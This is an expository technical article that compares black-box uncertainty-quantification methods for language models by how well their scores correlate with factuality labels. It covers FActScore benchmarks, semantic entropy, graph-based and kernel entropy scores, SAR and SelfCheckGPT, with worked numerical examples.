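# Comparing black-box uncertainty methods for language models by correlating their scores with factuality

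## What does a correlation benchmark of uncertainty scores test?

A large language model is a program that continues a text, and its false statements read as fluently as its true ones. Uncertainty quantification is the attempt to assign a number to a model's output so that readers know when to distrust it. One family of methods gives the model the same prompt several times and computes an uncertainty score, which is higher when the answers disagree more.

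Researchers often compare black-box uncertainty methods with a correlation benchmark. They take several hundred prompts and compute an uncertainty score for each. Separately, they give each of the model's answers a factuality label, which measures how much of the answer is true. Then they calculate the correlation between the scores and the labels. A method does well if the prompts with high uncertainty scores are also the ones with poor answers.

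### Why one prompt gets different answers

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Repeated answers are nearly identical if the software always picks the most probable token, but they vary if it picks at random according to the probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes the answers vary more, because the software picks improbable tokens more often.

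*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to explain why variation between samples is related to error. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model that saw Messi's name many times in training gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", the training text doesn't favor any particular profession, so the probabilities are nearly flat and the model picks one almost at random. Repeated samples will therefore usually agree on Messi's profession but differ on Smith's. A detail drawn from a flat distribution is probably wrong, and it is also unlikely to come up again.

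Full biographies show the same pattern. *Luq* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes three biographies of the actor Chadwick Boseman that Yi-34B-Chat wrote in answer to one prompt. In all three, he was born in Anderson, South Carolina, attended Howard University and played Jackie Robinson in the film "42". Three biographies of Jonathan Haagensen have much less in common. In one, he is a Danish actor born in Copenhagen in 1979. In the other two, he is Brazilian and was born in Rio de Janeiro, but the birth year is 1983 in one and 1974 in the other. A reader can tell without looking anything up that at least two of the three birth years are wrong.

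The inference can fail, as it does in the Boseman biographies. Two of them give his date of birth as November 1977 and one gives November 1976. In all three he dies at 43 in August 2020, which is only possible with the 1976 date, so the majority date is wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if a model has learned more false than true text about somebody, low disagreement no longer indicates accuracy. Answers can also disagree when none of them is wrong. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, give the example of asking when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. As of 2023, both 2017 and 2018 were fair answers, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season.

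### Access, confidence and the comparison of texts

A black-box method uses only the text that a model returns. A white-box method needs the token probabilities or the network's internal states. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, point out that many commercial models are available only through restricted interfaces that withhold these internals, which often leaves black-box methods as the only option. (Some papers use a middle term: Manakul and colleagues call a method "grey-box" if it needs token probabilities and nothing deeper. *Luq* counts such methods as white-box.)

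Lin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, which describes how widely the possible answers to a prompt spread, from confidence, which applies to one particular answer. If a model's prediction were a bell curve, its variance would measure uncertainty, while the confidence in a particular value would fall with that value's distance from the mean. The Haagensen prompt therefore has a single, high uncertainty score, but its three biographies can have different confidence scores. The Danish one should probably get the lowest, because neither of the others supports that nationality. A working uncertainty score correlates negatively with factuality and a working confidence score correlates positively, so papers that agree can report correlations with opposite signs.

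Both kinds of score need some way to decide whether two texts agree. Counting shared words is cheap, but it ignores word order and misses negation. Most recent methods instead use an NLI model, short for natural language inference. This is a classifier that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns a probability for each of three relations. Given the premise "Haagensen was born in Rio de Janeiro", the hypothesis "Haagensen was born in Brazil" is an entailment, "Haagensen was born in Copenhagen" is a contradiction, and "Haagensen has hosted a television show" is neutral. Order matters, since a birth in Brazil does not entail a birth in Rio. Internally the classifier computes a raw value $\ell$ for each relation and converts the three values into probabilities that sum to one:

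$$p(\text{entail}) = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{entail}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{entail}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{neutral}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{contradict}}}}$$

A method that uses these probabilities still counts as black-box because they come from a separate model. Lin and colleagues add that this second model can be much smaller than the one under test, because comparing two texts doesn't require facts such as where Haagensen was born.

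### From translations to biographies

The practice of judging such scores by correlation came from machine translation, where quality estimation means predicting how good a translation is without a human reference translation. The strongest systems learned to do this from large collections of human ratings. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, tried to do it without learning from ratings. One of their methods translated each sentence 30 times with dropout switched on, which disabled a random part of the network on each run, and measured the average similarity in wording among the 30 translations. They used the Pearson coefficient to compare this average with professional translators' quality ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The coefficient measures, from -1 to 1, how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

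In their Estonian examples, the method picks up larger differences between runs for a bad translation than for a good one. One sentence means "Nile perch and kapenta are fished from Lake Tanganyika". The system's translation mentioned a silver thread and a candle, and further runs produced a silver bullet, a carpenter and a coffin. The system did well on a sentence about a split between inner and outer views, and there the runs differed in little more than the choice between "split" and "gap".

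The coefficient for this method was 0.60 for Nepali to English and only 0.17 for English to German. Fomicheva and colleagues attributed the low German figure mainly to the data, since nearly all the German translations were good and there was little variation in quality to predict. A weak coefficient can thus come from the test material as well as from the method. Their technique used dropout, which requires control over the network, so it was not black-box. But the comparison used only the output text, and later benchmarks apply it to ordinary sampled answers under the name "lexical similarity".

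Manakul and colleagues applied this design to language models in 2023. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and sampled 20 more passages for each subject. Annotators graded each of the 1,908 sentences in the original passages 0 if it was accurate, 0.5 if it contained a minor inaccuracy and 1 if it contained a major one. Each passage's label was the average of its sentence grades. The study reported the Pearson and Spearman correlations between these labels and each method's scores. The Spearman correlation compares only how the labels and the scores rank the passages.

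Two things limited this setup. Human checking is slow and expensive, and a sentence is a coarse unit to grade. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. Their alternative, which most later benchmarks use in some form, replaces the sentence with the claim (they write "atomic fact"), a short statement that carries one piece of information. It also replaces truth in general with support from one named source, normally Wikipedia. The factuality of an answer $y$ is then a simple share:

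$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

In the automatic version, a language model splits the answer into claims, a retrieval program fetches Wikipedia passages relevant to each claim, and a second language model uses the passages to judge the claim true or false. In one variant, a claim counts as supported only if it also passes a further test. This test hides each token of the claim in turn and estimates from the source text how likely that token is.

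Min and colleagues checked the automatic version against human annotation of biographies of 183 people, at a cost of about four dollars per biography, and reported an error rate below 2%. Later papers often repeat this figure, but it is easy to misread. It is the gap between the estimated and human scores, averaged over all of one model's biographies, for the variant that suited that model best. The variant that came within 1.4 percentage points for InstructGPT missed by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. Averaging also lets wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. A correlation benchmark needs a label for every answer, and wrong verdicts are less likely to cancel out within a single answer. The choice of source also introduces errors. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that Wikipedia supports only about two fifths of the biography claims that a web search supports.

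FActScore also measures only precision, as noted in *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the tool. It does not penalize omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never explains how she came to the throne. A model that writes three safe sentences can therefore score higher than one that writes a full page. The method is still in use. *It's All Training* (2026) applied it to 500 Wikipedia subjects, using DeepSeek-V3 to split the answers into claims and judge them.

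### One biography, from prompt to data point

In 2024, *Luq* combined sampled answers, automatic labels, hundreds of prompts and a set of competing methods. The procedure for a single person is as follows.

The prompt is a request for "a short bio of the person" and lists what to cover, such as birth, education, career and awards. The model writes a first answer, then several more at a temperature of 0.7, each usually well over 200 words long. The method under test turns these answers into one uncertainty score.

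The first answer also goes to FActScore, which splits it into claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), which uses a similar protocol, illustrates this step with a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins. The sentence yields eight claims, including that he was born on October 31, 1930, that he is retired and that he was a test pilot. The last three are nested: he was the Command Module Pilot, he was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission, and he held that role in 1969. Every claim counts equally, so a model would lose one claim out of eight for getting the year wrong and three for getting the job wrong.

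The grading model marks each claim "yes" if the Wikipedia article supports it and "no" if the article contradicts it or never mentions it. If a biography contains 40 claims and the article supports 30 of them, its label is 0.75. The biography is then one point on a scatter plot, with its uncertainty score on one axis and its label on the other. Zhang and colleagues repeated this for 500 people and computed the Pearson and Spearman coefficients over the points for each combination of model and method.

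The *Luq* score averages over all the sampled answers, while the label comes from the first answer alone. If the Haagensen biographies had been sampled in a different order, the label could have changed, but the score would have stayed the same. Some of the scatter therefore depends on which answer happened to come first, and no uncertainty score of this kind could remove it. Bouchard and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using ten extra answers to compute a confidence score for the original answer, which is also the one they grade.

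The second is refusals. GPT-4 declined to answer about 13% of the biography prompts, and a refusal contains no claims to check. Zhang and colleagues defined a penalized version of the scores that gives each refusal a factuality of zero and an uncertainty of one, but left it out of their main correlations. That seems the right choice, because the penalty would strengthen the correlation simply by assigning every refusal the same extreme scores.

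### The prompt sets

The set of 500 people is called FactScore-Bio. Min and colleagues chose people with Wikipedia pages, separate from the 183 whose biographies they had annotated by hand, to cover many nationalities, professions and every level of fame. Biographies work well here because they consist mostly of specific, checkable statements. The range of fame also creates the spread in quality that the German translations lacked. On the hand-annotated set, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known.

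Bouchard and colleagues built FactScore-STEM-Geo to test whether results hold for other subjects. Its 400 prompts ask for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, human nerves and mountains, with 100 prompts for each category. They chose the entries with the longest Wikipedia articles in each category so that the grader would have enough text to check against. They acknowledge that this tilts the set toward well-documented topics, where models are less likely to make up facts.

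LongFact, which researchers at Google DeepMind released in 2024, is broader. GPT-4 wrote its 2,280 prompts, which cover 38 topics. The accompanying program checks claims using Google Search instead of a single article.

### Why factuality serves as the yardstick

A more direct test would compare each score with the model's true uncertainty. No such reference value exists. Zhang and colleagues observe that the field has no agreed definition of uncertainty for generated text. The nearest candidate is predictive entropy,

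$$H = -\sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\,\log p(r \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and the sum runs over every answer $r$ that the model could give. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. For answers of 200 words, nobody can carry out the sum, and a black-box user does not even have the probabilities. Entropy also treats two phrasings of the same biography as different answers, so it would be a doubtful standard even if someone could compute it.

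Researchers therefore test the score against what they want it for. *Luq* states the goal as a condition on any two prompts $x_i$ and $x_j$, with $U$ for uncertainty and $F$ for factuality:

$$U(x_i) \le U(x_j) \iff F(x_i) \ge F(x_j)$$

If the condition held for every pair, ordering the answers by uncertainty would exactly reverse their order by factuality. The condition concerns only ranking, so even when the correlation is high, a score of 0.3 need not mean that 30% of the claims are false. It also can't show which claims in an answer are wrong, because each answer enters the calculation as a single number.

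Factuality is thus a stand-in for uncertainty, and the benchmark tests whether a score computed without looking anything up puts a given set of prompts in roughly the order that a fact-checker would. If a model has learned a false account of someone's life and repeats it in every sample, a method that reports almost no disagreement has measured the spread of the answers correctly, but the result will count against it in the benchmark. Conversely, a method that reacted to something other than disagreement, such as how obscure the person is, could correlate well with factuality without measuring uncertainty at all.

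## How do methods that compare whole answers compute a score?

Most methods that compare whole answers follow three steps that Lin and colleagues set out. Each method samples $m$ answers to one prompt, gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1, and reduces the similarities to a single uncertainty score. The methods differ in how they measure and summarize similarity.

One of the paper's questions makes a convenient example: "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" Suppose that a model answers it four times. The first three answers name Olympia, in different words, and the fourth is "Corinth". Suppose also that any two Olympia answers have a similarity of 0.9, that Corinth has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them, and that every answer has a similarity of 1 to itself. These values fill a table, or matrix:

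$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.9 & 1 & 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.9 & 0.9 & 1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The similarities usually come from an NLI model. Lin and colleagues run it in both directions and average the two values. As the similarity, they tried both the probability of entailment and one minus the probability of contradiction. The choice matters for vague answers. When asked why the plague in Athens was so devastating, one model gave ten mostly useless answers, including "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". Such answers hardly contradict or entail one another, so the contradiction version indicated low uncertainty and the entailment version indicated high uncertainty.

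### Average word overlap

Lexical similarity is the simplest of the scores. It is the average, over all pairs of answers, of some measure $r$ of shared wording:

$$\text{LexSim} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} r(y_i, y_j)$$

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) used ROUGE-L for $r$. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas that the software package LM-Polygraph runs. There the average has a minus sign in front, so a higher value means more uncertainty. If the entries of $W$ were ROUGE-L values, the six pairs would average 0.5 and the uncertainty score would be −0.5.

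Real ROUGE-L values for the Zeus answers would be quite different, because ROUGE-L measures shared wording rather than shared meaning. "Olympia" and "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" agree, but they share only one word and get 0.22. "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia" and "Zeus was the patron god of Corinth" disagree, but they share six of their seven words and get 0.86.

### Counting meanings

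Kuhn and colleagues proposed grouping the answers by meaning first. Two answers belong to the same semantic set if each entails the other. The NLI model is given each answer together with the question, because "Paris" alone isn't a statement and so can't entail "The capital of France is Paris". A new answer joins a set if it matches the set's first member; otherwise it starts a new set. To check the grouping, they labeled 300 answers by hand and found that the NLI model was right 92.7% of the time on one collection of questions and 95.5% on another.

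The simplest score is then the number of semantic sets. In the example it is 2.

The papers use different rules to decide whether two answers belong in the same set. Kuhn and colleagues require the classifier to predict entailment in both directions. Lin and colleagues require only that entailment be more probable than contradiction. If the classifier gives Corinth and Olympia an entailment probability of 0.1, a contradiction probability of 0.05 and a neutral probability of 0.85, the first rule keeps them in separate sets, while the second merges them and counts a single meaning.

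Any such rule puts two answers either in the same set or in different sets, even when they partly agree. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave the date as 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers fell into separate sets and the method wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

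The count also ignores how large the sets are. Nine Olympias and one Corinth make two sets, and so do five of each.

### Semantic entropy, with and without token probabilities

Semantic entropy takes the sizes into account. It is the entropy formula from predictive entropy, applied to meanings instead of wordings:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

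Here $c$ is a semantic set and $p(s \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $s$ to prompt $x$. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with a question about the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead, ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but semantic entropy falls to 0.33 because it adds the probabilities of the two answers that mean Paris.

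In practice, $p(c \mid x)$ has to be estimated. Farquhar and colleagues propose a discrete version for models whose token probabilities are unavailable, which uses the share of sampled answers in each set. In the Zeus example, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 0.56. Nine answers of Olympia and one of Corinth would score 0.33, and an even split between the two cities would score 0.69. This version needs only text, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the version that uses token probabilities.

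The other versions multiply an answer's token probabilities to get the probability of the whole answer. Suppose these are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 for the Olympia answers and 0.04 for Corinth, so each set totals 0.04. Farquhar and colleagues rescale the totals to sum to one, which makes the two meanings equally likely and gives a score of 0.69. Kuhn and colleagues instead average $-\log p(c \mid x)$ over the sampled sets without rescaling, which gives 3.2. That average gives every set equal weight, however probable it is, and depends on the answers' absolute probabilities.

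Each extra token makes the product of token probabilities smaller, so long answers look improbable even when the model gave every token a high probability. Farquhar and colleagues therefore replace the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, as Kuhn and colleagues do in some cases. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025), which studies models that read retrieved documents before answering, keeps the unweighted average over sets and allows either the product or the geometric mean in it. Geometric means can add up to more than 1, which is one reason for the rescaling. For example, two answers in the same set with a mean of 0.8 each total 1.6.

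Agnimo and colleagues' formula keeps the plain products and rescales them over all the samples. As written, it counts an answer every time it appears, so a common answer gains from both its frequency and its probability. If ten samples split five, four and one among the Paris, Rome and London answers, the formula gives 0.77 instead of 0.94.

Only some of the methods called "semantic entropy" are black-box. The versions in Kuhn and colleagues, Soudani and colleagues, and Agnimo and colleagues need token probabilities, as does the main version in Farquhar and colleagues. Wang and Zhang use the same name for the discrete version, which doesn't need them.

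### Answers as a graph

Lin and colleagues point out that "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor completely different ones, but semantic sets must count them as one or the other. Their own scores keep the graded similarities. They treat the answers as points of a graph, where the line between any two answers is weighted by their similarity. The matrix $W$ lists these weights. An answer's degree is the sum of its row in $W$, which is 2.9 for each Olympia answer and 1.3 for Corinth. The degree matrix $D$ has the four answers' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

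The degree score measures how far the degrees fall short of their maximum. With $I$ for the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and "trace" for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, it is

$$U_{\text{Deg}} = \frac{\text{trace}(mI - D)}{m^2} = \frac{16 - 10}{16} = 0.375$$

Dividing an answer's degree by $m$ also gives its confidence score. The score is 0.725 for each Olympia answer and 0.325 for Corinth.

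The degree score is closely related to lexical similarity. It equals $(m-1)/m$ times one minus the average similarity between pairs, here three quarters of 0.5. If every prompt has the same number of answers and both scores use the same pairwise similarity, their correlations with factuality differ only in sign. When a benchmark with a fixed number of answers finds correlations of different sizes, the difference therefore comes from measuring similarity with an NLI model for the degree score and with word overlap for lexical similarity.

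The degree score is an average, so different patterns of similarity can produce the same score. It would also be 0.375 if all four answers were moderately similar, with a similarity of 0.5 for every pair.

### Eigenvalues of the Laplacian

The next two scores are meant to recover that pattern using eigenvalues. Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes the vector's direction, but the matrix's eigenvectors are only stretched or shrunk. The factor by which an eigenvector is stretched or shrunk is its eigenvalue.

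A graph's Laplacian is a matrix built from $W$ and $D$ whose smallest eigenvalues reflect how the points fall into groups. Lin and colleagues use the symmetric normalized Laplacian, which divides each similarity by the square roots of the two answers' degrees:

$$L_{\text{norm}} = I - D^{-1/2}\, W\, D^{-1/2}$$

If every similarity is either 0 or 1 and the answers form separate groups, the number of eigenvalues equal to zero is exactly the number of groups. With graded similarities there is usually only one zero, but a group that is almost separate still produces an eigenvalue close to it. The eigenvalue sum turns this into a soft count of meanings:

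$$U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

An eigenvalue of zero adds one to the count, and an eigenvalue of one or more adds nothing. In the example the eigenvalues are 0, 0.265, 0.966 and 0.966, so the score is about 1.80.

When no eigenvalue exceeds 1, the score equals the sum of one divided by each answer's degree, which is simpler to compute. Here that sum is $3/2.9 + 1/1.3$. The more similar an answer is to the others, the less it adds to the score. Three identical answers would add a third each, so together they would count as one meaning. The score here is below 2 because the Corinth answer is slightly similar to the Olympia answers, which raises its degree above 1.

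Lin and colleagues give two examples with ten real answers each. The score was slightly above 2 for a question about which band Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to, and almost 6 for one about what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier.

### Eccentricity and the choice of eigenvectors

Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors of the same Laplacian. Each eigenvector has one entry per answer. Taking the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues gives every answer $k$ numbers, which serve as its coordinates $v_j$ in a space where similar answers should lie close together. The uncertainty score measures how far the points spread around their average $\bar v$:

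$$U_{\text{Ecc}} = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert v_j - \bar v \rVert^2}$$

An answer's confidence score is the negative of its distance from the average. With $k = 2$, the uncertainty in the example is 1.00, and the confidence scores are −0.29 for each Olympia answer and −0.87 for Corinth.

The score depends heavily on $k$. The same four answers score 0.15 with one eigenvector, 1.00 with two, 1.41 with three and 1.73 with four. The last score is $\sqrt{3}$, as it would be for any four answers. Because the eigenvectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, the score always lies between $\sqrt{k-1}$ and $\sqrt{k}$. If $k$ were the same for every prompt, the answers would have little effect on the score.

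Lin and colleagues let $k$ vary by setting a cutoff for the eigenvalues. They chose the cutoff from values between 0.4 and 0.9, using 1,000 calibration questions with known correct answers. The score then mostly reflects the number of eigenvalues below the cutoff, so it amounts to another count of meanings. Small changes near the cutoff can change the score a lot. If the fourth answer is "Greece" instead of "Corinth" and has a similarity of 0.4 to each of the others, the second eigenvalue rises from 0.27 to 0.67. The score is still 1.00 with a cutoff of 0.7, but it drops to 0.08 with a cutoff of 0.6.

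Wang and Zhang define eccentricity as the average distance from the center, which gives 0.43 for the Corinth example. When the groups are perfectly separate, the original formula gives 1.00 for both a three-to-one split and an even split, while the average distance gives 0.43 for the first and 0.50 for the second. Two benchmarks that both report "eccentricity" may therefore rank prompts differently.

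### Kernel language entropy

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, wanted an entropy that respects degrees of similarity. Semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" just as strictly as it separates "apple" from "house". Their method also starts from a graph of the answers, but it uses the unnormalized Laplacian, $L = D - W$, and turns it into a heat kernel:

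$$K = e^{-tL}$$

This is like putting a unit of heat on one answer and letting it flow along the lines of the graph for a time $t$. The entries of $K$ are the amounts of heat that reach each of the other answers. In the example, heat spreads quickly among the Olympia answers and slowly to Corinth.

The last step is the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics. It applies to a symmetric matrix that has no negative eigenvalues and a trace of 1. The trace equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so these behave like probabilities, and the entropy formula works on them directly:

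$$\text{VNE}(K) = -\sum_{k} \lambda_k \log \lambda_k$$

It is zero when one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, and reaches its maximum of $\log m$ when all are equal.

For the Zeus answers, the eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0.4, 2.8 and 2.8. With $t = 1$, the eigenvalues of $K$ are $e^{0}$, $e^{-0.4}$, $e^{-2.8}$ and $e^{-2.8}$, or 1, 0.670, 0.061 and 0.061. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.558, 0.374, 0.034 and 0.034. The entropy of these values is about 0.92 nats out of a possible 1.39.

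Dividing the whole matrix by its trace is the simplest way to reach a trace of 1, but Nikitin and colleagues normalize each entry separately:

$$K_{ij} \leftarrow \frac{K_{ij}}{m\sqrt{K_{ii} K_{jj}}}$$

In the example this lowers the score only slightly, to 0.88. The difference matters more when the groups are fully separate and $t$ is large. Simple scaling then gives 0.69 whether four answers split three to one or evenly, so the score doesn't reflect the group sizes. The entry-by-entry formula gives 0.56 for the three-to-one split, which is exactly the discrete semantic entropy. The paper proves more generally that, for any grouping of the answers, some kernel has a von Neumann entropy equal to the semantic entropy.

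The choice of time $t$ also affects the entropy. If $t$ is too large, heat spreads evenly through any connected graph and the entropy falls toward zero, even when one answer is only weakly linked to the rest. If $t$ is too small, the entropy is high even for identical answers. Nikitin and colleagues choose $t$ either on validation questions or by plotting the entropy of artificial graphs and avoiding values where it falls close to zero. Agnimo and colleagues use $t = 0.3$. At that setting, with simple scaling, the Zeus answers score 1.31 and four identical answers would score 1.21 rather than zero. At $t = 1$, four identical answers would score 0.26.

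The choice of $t$ depends on how the edge weights are scaled, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling $t$. Nikitin and colleagues count entailment as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0, then add the two directions, so a weight can reach 2. Wang and Zhang average the directions instead, which has the same effect as halving $t$. Neither version needs token probabilities, but Nikitin and colleagues also tested a version that uses them and includes semantic entropy.

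### How the scores respond to different answers

The table compares the original example with two variations. In one, the fourth answer is "Greece", with a similarity of 0.4 to the others. In the other, two answers are "Olympia" and two are "Corinth", with similarities of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs. Eccentricity uses a cutoff of 0.7, and kernel entropy uses $t = 1$ with simple scaling.

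| Score | Three Olympia, one Corinth | Three Olympia, one Greece | Two Olympia, two Corinth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average pair similarity | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Semantic sets | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Degree score | 0.375 | 0.263 | 0.475 |
| Eigenvalue sum | 1.80 | 1.39 | 1.90 |
| Eccentricity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kernel entropy | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.08 |

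Semantic entropy doesn't distinguish Corinth from Greece, since neither forms a set with Olympia under two-way entailment. The eigenvalue sum does, but it barely changes for the even split, because it mostly counts groups and there are still about two. Kernel entropy changes in both cases. So does the plain degree score, which requires no eigenvalues and has nothing to tune beyond the similarity itself. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the choice of similarity generally mattered more than the choice among their three graph scores.

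### Why long answers are harder

Each Zeus answer makes one statement, but a biography makes dozens, and one biography entails another only if it supports every claim in it. If each biography contains 40 claims, and each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported by the other text, then one biography entails the other only 13% of the time, and they entail each other less than 2% of the time. Nearly every biography therefore forms its own semantic set. With ten samples, the number of sets stays close to 10 and discrete semantic entropy stays close to its maximum of 2.30. These scores can't track factuality because they hardly vary between famous and obscure people.

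For example, the conflicting birth dates alone are enough to split the Boseman biographies into different semantic sets, so counting the sets would make the Boseman and Haagensen prompts look much more alike than they are.

Graded similarities reduce this effect but don't eliminate it, because one number still summarizes all the agreements and disagreements between two texts. Wang and Zhang warn that answers with similar meanings may differ in crucial details. Word overlap is especially insensitive to such differences. If two 200-word biographies differ only in the year of birth, their ROUGE-L score is still 0.995.

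Long answers can also differ without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues considered regenerating each sentence of a biography and comparing the results, but the new sentences often covered different topics, such as the person's family in one version and profession in the next. This variation reflects uncertainty about the order in which to present the facts and is weak evidence of whether they are true. The researchers instead extracted individual claims from the biographies and computed semantic entropy for each one.

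## How do methods that weight or split answers compute a score?

Some methods give more weight to the parts of an answer that carry its meaning. Others split the answer into sentences or claims and score each one separately.

### Weighting words by relevance

*Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a weighting method called SAR. In one example, a model answers the question "What is the ratio of the mass of an object to its volume?" with "density of an object". The answer is "density", and "of" adds almost nothing to it, but the model may have given "of" a low probability, for instance because it could have stopped after "density". A score that sums the tokens' negative log probabilities then indicates high uncertainty because of an unimportant word.

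SAR measures the relevance of a token by deleting it. A separate model rates the similarity $g$, from 0 to 1, between the prompt $x$ plus the full answer $s$ and the same text without token $z_i$:

$$R(z_i) = 1 - \left| g\big(x \cup s,\; x \cup s \setminus \{z_i\}\big) \right|$$

Dividing each relevance by the sum over all tokens gives weights $\tilde R$ that add up to one. The token-level score is the weighted average

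$$\text{TokenSAR}(s) = -\sum_i \tilde R(z_i) \log p(z_i)$$

The table applies this to the example with made-up probabilities and weights.

| Token | Probability | $-\log p$ | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| density | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.167 |
| of | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.060 |
| an | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| object | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.021 |

The unweighted average is 0.86, and "of" accounts for 87% of it. TokenSAR is only 0.25. If "density" had a probability of 0.05 and "of" had 0.80, the unweighted average would still be 0.86, but TokenSAR would rise to 2.28.

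The sentence-level form compares the sampled answers with one another. (The paper calls each complete answer a "sentence".) An answer's relevance is its similarity to the other answers, weighted by their probabilities. SentSAR adds this relevance to the answer's own probability and averages over all $m$ answers:

$$\text{SentSAR} = -\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j} \log\Big( p(s_j) + \frac{1}{t} \sum_{k \neq j} g(s_j, s_k)\, p(s_k) \Big)$$

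Duan and colleagues set $t$ to 0.001, which multiplies the relevance by 1,000, so an answer's own probability hardly affects the score. They preferred graded similarity to semantic sets because, in a manual check of 120 questions with longer answers, they judged about 37% of the entailment predictions undesirable.

The combined form, SAR, replaces each $p(s)$ in this formula with $p'(s) = e^{-\text{TokenSAR}(s)}$. (The published equation has a wrong index in the inner sum.) $p'(s)$ is a geometric mean of the token probabilities, weighted by relevance. For "density of an object" it is 0.78, while the plain product of those probabilities is 0.03.

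All three forms need token probabilities, which Duan and colleagues list as a limitation. SAR as published is therefore not a black-box method, and anyone who includes it in a black-box comparison has to report what replaced the probabilities. The replacement can change the method completely. If every answer gets the same probability, SentSAR depends only on the similarities between answers and is closely related to the degree score. TokenSAR gives every answer the same score if all tokens are assigned equal probability.

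In *AGSC*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report SAR results for GPT-4.1-mini without explaining this step. The same table omits semantic entropy for that model, on the grounds that methods needing internal access don't apply to it. If the researchers did have token probabilities for SAR, they could have computed semantic entropy too.

### Checking sentences against other answers

The NLI version of SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul and colleagues, splits the original answer into sentences and checks each one against the $n$ other sampled answers. The other answer $y_j$ is the premise and the sentence $s$ is the hypothesis. The score uses the classifier's raw values for entailment and contradiction and leaves out the neutral class:

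$$\text{Contradiction}(s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{contradict}}(y_j, s)}}{e^{\ell_{\text{entail}}(y_j, s)} + e^{\ell_{\text{contradict}}(y_j, s)}}$$

The average over the sentences is the score for the answer. One minus this average is a confidence score.

*Luq* builds on this. Its support value, $P(\text{entail} \mid s, y')$, has the entailment term in the numerator instead. Zhang and colleagues average the support over the sentences of an answer $y_i$ and over the other answers $y'$, which gives the confidence $C(y_i)$. They repeat this for each of the $n+1$ answers:

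$$U(x) = \frac{1}{n+1} \sum_{i=0}^{n} \big(1 - C(y_i)\big)$$

LUQ drops the neutral class, so the entailment and contradiction values always add up to one, and it makes no difference which of them the score uses. Zhang and colleagues chose entailment so that irrelevant text wouldn't count as agreement, which would be a good reason if the neutral class were still there. With the same classifier and sentences, the LUQ score is exactly the SelfCheckGPT score averaged over every answer instead of computed for only the first.

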